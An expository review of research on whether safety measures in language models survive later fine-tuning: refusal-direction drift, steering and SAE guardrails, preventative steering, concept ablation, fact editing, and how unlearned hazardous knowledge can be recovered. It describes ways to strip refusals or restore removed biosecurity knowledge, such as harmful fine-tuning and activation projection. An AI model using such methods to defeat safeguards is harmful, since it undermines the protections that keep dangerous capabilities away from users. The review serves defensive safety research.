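A steering vector computed before fine-tuning may no longer fit the model afterward. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models for ten epochs on a mix of logical reasoning and general dialogue. At each checkpoint, they re-estimated the refusal direction and measured its cosine similarity to the original. The direction drifted in all three models, most sharply in the first epoch. The drift was strong in the deeper layers of every model, though in Qwen2 it peaked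 in the middle layers.

If later fine-tuning shifts the refusal direction, projecting out a previously stored direction removes less of the refusal signal. For example, if the current direction had a cosine of 0.8 with the stored one, the projection would leave 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of the signal's component along the current direction.

Du and colleagues guessed that drift was one reason why fine-tuned models refuse less. They added a penalty to the training loss that keeps each token's component along the original direction close to its starting value:

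L = L_task + α · Σ |dᵀh_now − dᵀh_start|.

A moderate α reduced the drift and the loss of refusals without hurting task performance. A larger α protected refusals further, but the model learned the task less well. This supports their guess, though some of the protection may come from the activation penalty restricting training in general.

*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) measured two ways an old direction can lose its effect. The paper studied a refusal cone, which is a set of several directions and their positive combinations. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on just ten harmful examples, harmful requests produced a weaker signal inside the original cone, and a cone estimated afresh from the fine-tuned model had rotated away from the original. The fine-tuned model complied with 69% to 75% of harmful requests, depending on the benchmark. The paper's own method penalizes changes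 inside the original cone and kept compliance at 2% or less. It also lowered accuracy on grade-school math problems from 76% to 67%, so it may work partly by making the model learn less from any data, including the harmful examples.

Other directions remain more effective after fine-tuning. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a test in which researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 0% to 40.7%. The researchers steered the fine-tuned model with an honesty vector taken from the original model. Two versions of the steering reduced the share to 24.2% and 20.8%, reversing 41% and 49% of the increase. On a separate honesty test, the steered model scored higher than the original.

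The old honesty vector still had a useful effect after fine-tuning. The paper concludes from this that fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction, but a moderate rotation could have produced the same numbers.

How well a vector transfers also depends on how much training separates the two models. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train vectors that improve mathematical reasoning, then moved them between related versions of the same model. They scored each transfer relative to the gain from vectors trained directly on the receiving model.

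| Vectors moved from → to | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base → chat version | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Base → math version | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Chat → base version | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Math → chat version | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

The top two rows correspond to a developer who fine-tunes a model and keeps the old vector. Vectors from the base model kept most of their benefit in the chat versions but only about a third in the math versions, which had a long additional round of training on mathematics. In one case, a transferred vector made the model worse. All of these vectors add an ability, so a vector that suppresses a behavior might transfer differently.

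### Sparse-autoencoder guardrails

Some researchers steer with many small features instead of a single direction. These features can come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) used one to build a guardrail for the small open model Gemma 2 2B.

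The guardrail uses features that are much more active on the forget set than on the retain set. It measures the share of a prompt's tokens that activate any of these features. If the share exceeds a threshold, chosen so that about 95% of ordinary texts stay below it, the guardrail sets these features to a large negative value at every token. On biosecurity questions that the model had always answered correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 29.6%. The best RMU configuration lowered it only to 50%. The two methods had similar accuracy on general knowledge.

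Muhamed and colleagues argue that the guardrail should outlast fine-tuning because a model's activations take shape in pretraining and change little afterwards. They support this with high cosines between activations before and after fine-tuning. But an activation can stay similar overall while one part of it changes completely. If fine-tuning erases a feature that accounts for 10% of an activation's squared length, the cosine between the old and new activations is still 0.95. The measured drift of the refusal direction shows that such local changes happen.

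Their relearning test is more direct. They fine-tuned several versions of the model for ten epochs on the biosecurity test questions themselves:

| Protection | Accuracy on the questions during fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| RMU alone | Rose quickly and ended above the fine-tuned original model |
| Guardrail, switched on after fine-tuning | Rose slowly |
| Guardrail, active only during fine-tuning | Near chance for about six epochs, then recovered |
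| Guardrail, active during and after fine-tuning | Near chance through epoch seven |
| RMU, plus the guardrail after fine-tuning | Near chance throughout |

The slow rise in the second row counts against the stability argument, since a guardrail on fixed activations shouldn't have weakened at all. But the test was severe because training on the questions teaches the answers directly, so some of the rise may be new learning that bypasses the selected features. The combination with RMU held for all ten epochs, though only on one small model.

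The results apply only if the attacker reaches the model through an API, because someone with the weights could skip the guardrail. They suggest that a company selling fine-tuning as a service should keep the guardrail on while customers train.

### Adding an unwanted trait during training

Steering during fine-tuning can also protect a model after the steering stops. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions for character traits such as sycophancy, a tendency to make things up, or "evil". Each vector is the mean activation over answers that show the trait minus the mean over answers that oppose it. In preventative steering, the developer adds this vector to the activations while the model trains on data that would teach the trait, then removes it for normal use. The usual explanation is that the vector already supplies the trait, so training changes the weights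 less to produce it.

Chen and Arditi (2025) compared preventative steering with ordinary inference-time steering in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*. They taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff, which raised its accuracy on them from 6% to 93% but also made it more prone to hallucinate. Subtracting the hallucination vector at inference time returned hallucination to its original level, but accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%. With preventative steering, the model reached the same level of hallucination and kept 79% accuracy.

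In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) examined why it works. They trained the same Qwen model on malicious answers and had another model score its later answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. Without protection, the score reached 91.7. Adding the "evil" vector reduced it to 33.3 at moderate strength and to 2.8 at the highest strength they tried. A random vector of the same length barely helped.

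Strong steering also blocks learning that the developer wants. In one version of the data, every malicious answer was in capital letters. The model learned to write 99.4% of its text in capitals without steering, but only 50.8% with moderate steering.

To explain the effect, Grant and colleagues looked at the gradient, which gives the direction in which training would move an activation to reduce the model's prediction error. On the malicious data, training at first pushed activations along the "evil" vector, with a mean cosine of 0.012. When the vector was already added, training pushed them in the opposite direction, with a mean cosine of −0.021. These cosines are small because an activation has thousands of dimensions.

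The reversal follows from the strength of the vector. If ε is the strength and L the loss, the chain rule gives

dL/dε = Σ ⟨∇L, v⟩,

with the sum running over all tokens. The loss is therefore lowest at the strength where the push along v changes sign, which was about 0.75 on these data. Below that, the vector helps the model predict the malicious answers. Above it, the vector supplies more of the trait than the answers contain, and training pushes the other way. At a strength of 2, the trained model's own activations ended up further from "evil" than those of the original model.

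Grant and colleagues tested the explanation by controlling the gradient directly, without adding a vector. When they forced the gradient's component along the "evil" direction to point away from the trait, training on malicious data for one epoch produced a score of 0.5, compared with 90.0 normally. When they forced it toward the trait, training on harmless data produced a score of 97.7. The same manipulation along a random direction had no effect.

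But the gradient shift is only part of the mechanism. Deleting this component during preventative steering raised the score from 23.6 to 43.2, which weakened the protection but did not eliminate it. The size of the shift is also a poor predictor of the benefit. On the same Qwen model, steering against hallucination shifted the gradient strongly but lowered the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

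Preventative steering can also remove a trait the model already has. Grant and colleagues first trained a model to be moderately malicious, with a score of 34.3, and then continued training on similar data with the vector added. The score fell to 2.1, 28 points lower than after the same training without the vector. The removal is trained into the weights, but its durability is unknown because none of these studies fine-tuned the protected models again after switching off the steering.

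### Blocking a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes the unwanted concept unavailable during training. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe it as projecting activations away from a subspace that represents the concept, both when the model computes its output and when the optimizer computes the gradient. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the model uses

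h′ = h − QQᵀh,

and a gradient g passes back through the same projection as g − QQᵀg. Later layers receive no signal in the subspace, and nothing pushes earlier layers to write one. The model has to learn the task some other way, and the developer drops the projection afterwards.

Researchers have tried CAFT mainly against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models CAFT's inventors tested, with 24 and 32 billion parameters. It also notes that CAFT requires training sparse autoencoders for each new model and interpreting their features by hand.

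Grant and colleagues' results suggest that blocking the gradient may not be enough. When they removed the gradient's component along the "evil" direction and added no vector, the model still reached a score of 89.6. CAFT also removes the concept from the activations and usually covers several directions, so this wasn't a test of CAFT. The choice of directions also matters. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), keeping fine-tuning perpendicular to one persona's direction reduced misalignment for that persona specifically. The experiment covered one model family, and some results came from single runs.

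Riché and colleagues compared preventative steering and CAFT in nine setups where the training data taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as answering in French and emergent misalignment. On average, preventative steering was among the better existing methods at keeping the wanted trait while suppressing the unwanted one, and CAFT was not, but the confidence intervals were too wide for a firm ranking. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* compares preventative steering with three methods that don't add a vector. Mixing ordinary instruction examples into the training data worked best overall, provided the researchers chose examples that an aligned and a misaligned model predict differently.

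### Side effects on refusal

Chen and Arditi found that preventative steering left general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, almost unchanged. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (November 2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested whether the method also leaves refusal alone. They trained two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B on data that teach sycophancy or hallucination, added the matching vector at increasing strengths, and ran three safety benchmarks on the resulting models.

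Steering against hallucination changed refusal far more than it changed hallucination. On HarmBench, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 61% to 22% on Llama, from 72% to 4% on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and from 91% to 6% on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. Hallucination scores stayed at or above 70 out of 100 on all three models. Most of the change in refusal came at steering strengths that hardly changed hallucination.

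Training on the hallucination data probably damaged the Llama model's refusal of harmful requests. Without steering, the model complied with 61% of the HarmBench requests after training on those data, but with only 8% after training on the sycophancy data. The vector's apparent benefit may therefore be mostly that it prevented this damage.

Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, which differed between the HarmBench and XSTest benchmarks. On Llama, the HarmBench success rate rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest fell by about two points. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of this size may be noise. The difference between benchmarks was clearer on the larger Qwen model, where the HarmBench result was 48% with and without steering, but compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%.

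## Deleted neurons and rewritten facts after retraining

Steering edits act on a direction that runs through the whole model. A developer can also make local edits, either by switching off the neurons that respond to a concept or by rewriting the few matrices that supply a fact. Later training can undo the effects of both kinds of local edit.

### Deleting the neurons for place names

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) ran an early test of deletion in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They trained three small models to label names of people, places and organizations in text. They then ranked every neuron by how differently it responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the models on the same task.

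The scores below are F1 scores across all kinds of names. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the true names that the model finds.

| Stage | DistilBERT | DistilGPT2 | DistilGPT2, random half deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After deletion | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
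| After 8 epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all its ability and regained it in two passes through the data, which gives a retained effect of 0.02. Networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part without retraining, which is called self-repair, but the score of 0.034 shows little sign of it here. In DistilGPT2, deleting random neurons did more damage than deleting the place-name neurons, so the ranking apparently missed the neurons most important to this model.

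The concept reappeared mostly in earlier layers. Before the deletion, DistilBERT's last layer held 22% of the neurons most selective for place names, the largest share of any layer. After retraining it held 9%, and layer 4 held the largest share, 20%. These shares come from ranking neurons against each other, so they show where the concept was strongest but not how strong it was.

Neurons that came to represent the concept had often responded to something similar before. One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT originally responded most to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its top words included "Damascus" and "Palestinian", and after eight it responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" as well as to "Bronze" and "Egyptian". Lo and colleagues caution that this link between old and new concepts is a loose tendency.

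The experiment's main weakness is that it reused the original task's data, including the labeled place names, for retraining. The recovery therefore reflects both relearning and new learning. DistilGPT2 finished well above its original score, so it clearly learned something new during retraining.

Comparison with a model that never had the concept would help to distinguish recovery of old learning from learning afresh. *Lost but not erased* (2026) reports such a comparison for speech models. The researchers trained models on German, switched them to French, and later taught them German again. These models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models with no earlier German, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the earliest layers.

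A disrupted mechanism can also regrow in its original place. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), researchers disrupted a model's mechanism for choosing a later year, then retrained the model for three epochs on the original examples. An attention head that had dropped out of the mechanism returned with its old function. Because this retraining also used the original task's data, the result has the same weakness.

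### Three ways to rewrite a fact

Fact editing usually treats an MLP's output matrix W as a memory. The matrix maps a key k, a vector that encodes a subject such as Michael Jordan, to a value Wk, which carries facts about him. To make the model output "baseball" as Jordan's sport, the developer changes W so that the same key maps to a different value.

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), can rewrite thousands of facts at once. For each fact, it searches for a vector that makes the model give the new answer when added to the residual stream at the subject's last token. It then divides this vector among several MLPs, those in layers 3 to 8 of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, and calculates the weight change that each one needs:

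Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the facts to be changed, and R is the difference between the values the developer wants and the values W currently returns. C₀ summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text and keeps the change to W small in the directions most common among those keys. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time.

MEMIT allows some damage to other facts in order to make an edit succeed. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a projection that prevents most of this damage. The method collects keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and restricts the edit to their null space, the directions in which these keys have almost no component. For example, if all the old keys lay along (1, 0), the edit could respond only to the second coordinate. It could still change a fact with the key (0.6, 0.8), while the old facts kept the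 same values. In a test of 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B from CounterFact, a set of true statements paired with false replacements, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% and MEMIT on 65.7%.

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduces MEND, which starts from an ordinary fine-tuning step. For a single token, the gradient for a weight matrix W is the product δuᵀ of two vectors, where u is the matrix's input and δ is the gradient at its output. Small editor networks transform the two vectors, and the edit subtracts a multiple of their new product from W. For a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix, the networks process 20,000 numbers instead of 100 million. Mitchell and colleagues trained them on sample edits so that an edit would also change the answer to a rephrased question but leave unrelated answers alone.

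### Rewritten facts after unrelated fine-tuning

In the preprint *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits outlast fine-tuning across 232 configurations. They rewrote 100, 1,000 or 10,000 facts, then trained the models on 170,000 commonsense reasoning examples unrelated to the edits. They used full fine-tuning, LoRA, and DoRA, a variant of LoRA that handles the size and direction of the weights separately.

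The table gives results for 1,000 edits from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. An edit succeeds if the model produces the new answer. The retained effects are derived from the success rates.

| Model and method | Unedited | Edited | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning | Retained, LoRA | Retained, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 23.5% | 99.1% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 98.7% | 0.81 | 1.00 |
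| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 32.8% | 77.9% | 43.5% | 45.2% | 81.2% | 0.24 | 1.07 |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 32.8% | 93.1% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 24.7% | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Llama2, AlphaEdit | 45.6% | 93.2% | 50.5% | 51.5% | 24.4% | 0.10 | −0.45 |

The edit's success rate in Llama2 fell from 93.23% to 50.45% after LoRA fine-tuning. The unedited model already gave the target answer 45.6% of the time, so only about a tenth of the edit's effect was left. LoRA keeps the original weights frozen, so the edit was still in place when most of its effect disappeared. The refusal edits that Glass and colleagues studied likewise stayed intact while refusals came back.

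Full fine-tuning left the edits in GPT-J almost intact, but GPT-J also learned less from it than from LoRA. The unedited model's average score on eight reasoning tasks rose from 11.6% to 37.4% after full fine-tuning and to 64.2% after LoRA. In Llama2, full fine-tuning did general damage, lowering accuracy on related but unedited facts from 34% to 15%, so the collapse of the edits is weak evidence that edits are especially fragile.

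These differences make the averages hard to interpret. Across the zsRE results for the three models, the success rate fell by an average of 38.1% of its value under full fine-tuning, 30.5% under LoRA and 28.7% under DoRA. (The paper's summary table swaps the LoRA and DoRA labels.) The average for full fine-tuning includes a 4.5% fall in GPT-J and a 74.4% fall in Llama2.

A success rate can also hide changes in individual facts, because fine-tuning makes some failed edits succeed. For example, an edit meant to change Symeon of Polotsk's native language from Russian to French had no effect at first, but the model answered "French" after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues therefore introduced the edit flip ratio, the share of initially successful edits that fail after fine-tuning.

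The flip ratios in the preprint conflict with its success rates. After MEMIT editing and LoRA fine-tuning, GPT-J still favored the new answer for 94.3% of 10,000 CounterFact edits, so at most 5.7% can have flipped, but the preprint reports a flip ratio of 22.4%. The success rates are probably more reliable.

### Why AlphaEdit edits may be fragile

Cheng and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit's edits decay more than MEMIT's. The Llama2 results support this conclusion, since with 100 zsRE edits the retained effect after LoRA was 0.26 for AlphaEdit and 0.76 for MEMIT. GPT2-XL showed the same pattern under full fine-tuning, but under LoRA the retained effect was slightly higher for AlphaEdit than for MEMIT.

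The proposed explanation is the null-space projection, which confines an edit to directions that other knowledge hardly uses. The edit may therefore depend on a small part of each key. If that part has length 0.1 in a key of length 1, and fine-tuning an earlier layer shifts it by 0.05, the edit's contribution can change by half. An edit that responds to the whole key would change by about 5%. This would explain how an edit can fail while its weights stay frozen, but other mechanisms are possible.

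### Fine-tuning only some of the layers

Cheng and colleagues report that fine-tuning only the non-edited layers can erase more edits than fine-tuning every layer, even though it leaves the edited layers unchanged. In GPT-J with 100 MEMIT edits, edit success fell from 99.1% to 89.9% when DoRA tuned every layer and to 86.4% when it tuned only the non-edited ones. Tuning only the edited layers did the least damage, leaving success at 95.8%. These gaps are small given that only 100 facts were edited.

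The preprint reports a much larger gap for Llama2 with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, with 90.6% after tuning every layer and 60.3% after tuning only the non-edited ones. The 90.6% seems to be a mistake, since it and the accompanying scores for the unedited and edited models match the paper's results for GPT2-XL. Elsewhere, the paper reports 56.9% for Llama2, which would mean that leaving the edited layers untuned helped slightly.

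Most of the Llama2 edits' effect still disappeared when the edited layers were frozen during fine-tuning. An edit works only if earlier layers supply the right key to the edited matrix and later layers turn the matrix's value into an answer, so training either set of layers can break the edit.

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that freezing layers helped edited facts survive fine-tuning. They edited single facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. When they edited layer 1 and fine-tuned only the layers after the 40th, the edited facts lasted as well as facts from pretraining. They also edited layer 10 and fine-tuned five layers at a time, and the edits degraded most when those five layers were centered on layer 10.

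The two studies may be compatible. Wen and Zhang got their best result by freezing every layer up to the edit and many after it, which keeps the keys unchanged, whereas Cheng and colleagues left the layers before the edit free to change. Freezing so much of a model makes it learn the new task more slowly and with fewer weights.

### Edited facts compared with original ones

Wen and Zhang also asked whether edited facts are weaker than facts learned in pretraining. They chose 50 facts to edit and 100 to leave alone, all of which the model had recalled correctly and with some confidence. They removed any fine-tuning text that shared key words with these facts, so that training would not contradict the edits or repeat the original facts.

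They compared three kinds of edit on Llama3-8B. ROME, MEMIT's predecessor, rewrites one fact in one layer. Plain fine-tuning trains a single layer on the new fact. MALMEN, like MEND, uses a trained network to produce the weight change. After instruction fine-tuning, the models still gave these shares of the answers:

| Editing method | Edited facts | Original facts |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
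| Fine-tuning one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

Fine-tuning lowered the success rate of MALMEN's edits by about 18 points and barely affected the original facts. The two columns end up close because they started at different levels. Every edit had succeeded before fine-tuning, whereas the editing itself had already reduced the original facts from 100% to about 80%. MALMEN also edited the last six layers while the other methods edited an early one, so its advantage over them may come from the location.

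Wen and Zhang suggest that pretraining makes a fact robust by presenting it in many different phrasings, while an edit often uses one phrasing and changes a few layers. The durability of edits also depended on the format of the later training data. On GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits were among the least durable after training on web text but the most durable after training on short factual statements like the ones used for editing.

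### Fading edits and returning behavior

After retraining, an inserted fact may fade or a deleted behavior may return. Both changes bring the model closer to its earlier state, but they are different kinds of evidence. Almost any disturbance can weaken an inserted answer, while the old answer can come back only if the weights still contain it or the later data supply it.

Wen and Zhang found that when an edit faded under later fine-tuning, the model usually switched to a related word and seldom returned to its original answer. In one case, they used ROME to make GPT-2 XL name Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, which raised the probability of "Apple" to 99.2%. After two epochs of fine-tuning on unrelated web text, the most likely answer was "Intel", at 24.7%, and neither "Apple" nor the true answer, "Microsoft", was in the top three. The retained effect was close to 0 when measured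 by the probability of "Apple", but roughly 0.7 or higher when measured by that of "Microsoft", which was 25.8% before the edit and no more than about 8% after fine-tuning.

Results on CounterFact give more evidence that the original answers return, because an edit counts as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one. Cheng and colleagues made 10,000 edits to Llama2 with AlphaEdit and found that success fell from 87.4% to 37.9% after LoRA fine-tuning. For most of the facts, the true answer was therefore again more probable than the replacement, although a third answer may have been more probable than either.

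A developer who overwrites a dangerous fact should track both the old answer and the replacement. Even if the old answer does not reappear during unrelated training, the weights may still contain it. Deeb and Roger, for example, recovered most of the pretrained knowledge from models trained to give wrong answers.

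## Relearning after unlearning

Unlearning targets a whole body of text, such as thousands of papers on dangerous pathogens, whereas fact editing replaces selected answers. Deeb and Roger found that unlearned knowledge can return after training on data that do not contain it. Researchers disagree about which data bring it back.

### Three unlearning losses

Most unlearning methods minimize a loss with two terms. The forget term makes the model worse on the forget set, and the retain term preserves its performance on the retain set.

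Gradient difference has the simplest forget term. Ordinary training makes a text more probable, and gradient ascent does the opposite on the forget set. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set:

L = E_forget[log p_θ(y|x)] − α · E_retain[log p_θ(y|x)].

Here p_θ(y|x) is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to text y after input x, E is an average over a dataset, and α sets the strength of the retain term. The forget term has no minimum, because log p falls without limit as p approaches zero. The optimizer can therefore keep damaging the model long after it has stopped giving the answers.

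Negative preference optimization (NPO) slows down as it succeeds. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original through the ratio r = p_θ(y|x) / p_ref(y|x), and its forget term is

L_forget = −(2/β) · E_forget[log σ(−β log r)],

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by a weight:

w = 2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ).

At the start r = 1 and w = 1, so NPO begins as gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, the weight w drops to 0.24 once the log-probability of an answer has fallen by 20 nats, and to 0.01 after 50 nats. This drop in weight doesn't always prevent the model from breaking down. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) applied NPO alone to hazardous knowledge in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, but their models quickly broke down, so they added a retain term.

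RMU works on activations instead of answers. Its loss is

L = E_forget[(1/n) Σ ‖h_θ − c·u‖²] + α · E_retain[(1/n) Σ ‖h_θ − h_ref‖²],

where the sums run over the n tokens of a text, h_θ is the activation at a chosen layer, and h_ref is the same activation in the original model. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, and c sets how far out the target lies. The forget term pulls every token of hazardous text toward the same meaningless point. The retain term holds the activations of other text where they were.

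The developer draws the random vector u once and keeps it. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, point out that drawing a new vector at each step would pull the activations in directions nearly perpendicular to one another, leaving them about where they started. They also prove that, with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between u and any given concept direction exceeds 0.05 in at most 1.2% of draws.

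Łucki and colleagues observed that, in a model trained with RMU, hazardous keywords distort the activations of all later tokens in the prompt, and the model then writes gibberish.

### Recovery from ten examples

Łucki and colleagues compared the unlearning methods RMU and NPO with ordinary safety training on Zephyr-7B. For the safety training they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The preferred answer was a refusal, and the rejected answer was the correct option of a multiple-choice question. NPO's forget term is derived from DPO but uses only the rejected answer.

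The study used the published RMU model, along with NPO and DPO versions trained for the study on questions that a GPT-4 model wrote from WMDP's documents. Each version was then fine-tuned with LoRA on a few examples and tested on WMDP's biosecurity questions.

| | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 64.4% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| After removal | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After ten retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
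| After five forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Retained effect, ten retain-set examples | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Retained effect, five forget-set examples | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

The retain set covers general biology and excludes the papers behind the test questions. After training on ten passages from this set, the RMU model regained the answers to roughly 400 questions. It could hardly have learned that many answers from ten passages, so the knowledge must have survived unlearning. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three versions recovered completely.

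NPO's effect lasted longest, though two-thirds of it disappeared after fine-tuning on ten examples. NPO also did more general damage than RMU, lowering MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 52.1%, compared with 57.1% for RMU. Damage alone doesn't explain NPO's durability, since DPO lowered MMLU accuracy further, to 49.7%, and still lost more of its effect. Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in NPO.

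They conclude that unlearning is not fundamentally different from safety training. The DPO scores support this. Refusing does not lower a WMDP score, so DPO must have made the correct answer letters less likely as well as teaching refusals.

### The disturbance that RMU adds

Łucki and colleagues also undid RMU without any training. Projecting certain directions out of the activations while the model ran raised its accuracy to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's. The same kind of intervention raised accuracy to only 45.1% for NPO and 50.7% for DPO, which gives retained effects of 0.55 and 0.38.

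A projection only deletes part of an activation, so it is unlikely to supply hundreds of missing answers. The knowledge was therefore almost certainly still in the RMU model's weights. It was easy to reach because RMU's loss pulls activations on all hazardous text toward one vector. This adds much the same disturbance to every hazardous prompt, and the model works normally once that disturbance is removed. RMU had changed only three of the model's 32 layers and left the later ones unchanged.

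Deeb and Roger's warning about probes applies here too. When Łucki and colleagues converted each layer's activations directly into answers, the best layer scored 31.8% for the RMU model, not far above chance, and 48.2% for the DPO model.

### Relearning from loosely related text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, studied fine-tuning on data that relate to a forgotten answer but don't contain it. In one test, they used gradient ascent to make the small model Phi-1.5 unlearn ten fictional authors from the TOFU benchmark. They then fine-tuned it on questions that left out one book by each author, and asked it about that book. One author had written *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. When asked to complete the list of this author's books, the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After fine-tuning on questions that mentioned only the first book, it answered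 "Le Petit Sultan". The model is very unlikely to have guessed that title, so its weights must have retained it.

In another test, researchers fine-tuned an unlearned Llama 2 model on Harry Potter excerpts that didn't name Hermione Granger, and the model began to name her again. Recovery exceeded 70% in both tests after light unlearning, and it became harder as the unlearning went further. In the TOFU test, recovery fell after about 40 steps of fine-tuning, however long the unlearning had lasted.

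Hu and colleagues also tested whether public information could reverse unlearning on WMDP. They applied five unlearning methods, including gradient difference and NPO, then fine-tuned the models on paragraphs of general knowledge and had GPT-4 rate the models' written answers. On one question about influenza, the rating fell from 8 to 1 after unlearning and returned to 8 after fine-tuning. The unlearned model had written gibberish and the rating depends on relevance, so part of the gain may come from the model writing fluently again rather than from recovering facts.

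### Topic or sentence form

The natural explanation for these results is that the fine-tuning data shared subject matter with the forgotten topic. BLUR, a benchmark that several of the same researchers released in 2025, supports this explanation. It sorts fine-tuning data into high, medium and low relevance to the forgotten topic, and models recovered more of the forgotten knowledge when the data was more relevant.

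*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) identifies two flaws in BLUR's comparison of related and unrelated data. BLUR trained for one pass over datasets of different sizes, so the larger ones produced more weight updates. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a single measurement can miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues trained on every dataset for the same number of steps and used the peak recovery from each run, the advantage of related data largely disappeared. Training on "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much knowledge of Harry Potter as training on passages about Harry himself.

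They propose that sentence form matters more than topic, and their best evidence comes from TOFU. They made Llama 2 7B unlearn ten authors and tested whether it could still give their full names. One fine-tuning set asked other questions about the same authors. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the test questions. In one comparison, the model produced these shares of the forgotten names:

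| Fine-tuning steps | Same authors, other questions | Other authors, same form |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

As a control, Yoon and colleagues gave the same fine-tuning to a model whose training data excluded the ten authors. It never produced their names, so the fine-tuning data hadn't leaked the answers.

The researchers attribute the recovery to stock phrases that begin many of the forgotten answers, such as "The full name of the author is". Unlearning lowers the probability of every word in an answer, but it lowers the probability of the repeated opening much more than that of the name. Fine-tuning on other authors restores the opening, and the model then completes it with the forgotten name. When the researchers supplied the opening, the unlearned model gave the right name about 90% of the time without any fine-tuning. Rewording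 the forget questions in many ways before unlearning prevented the recovery.

In the same setup, safety-trained models, which had learned to refuse or to say they didn't know, recovered almost completely within a few steps. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO recovered less, which is consistent with NPO ranking above DPO in the biosecurity test. Yoon and colleagues also report that LoRA restored names faster than full fine-tuning, but LoRA's learning rate was 50 times higher, so the comparison is weak evidence about LoRA itself.

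The tests on real knowledge are less convincing. The Harry Potter test compared fine-tuning on passages about the character with fine-tuning on short questions and answers about other fictional worlds. The passages restored little of the model's performance, even though they contained answers to five of the ten test questions, while the questions and answers about other worlds restored a lot. But some scores ended up higher than before unlearning, probably because the fine-tuning had taught the model, which wasn't a chat model, to answer short questions well. The experiment lacks a control in which the original model gets the same training.

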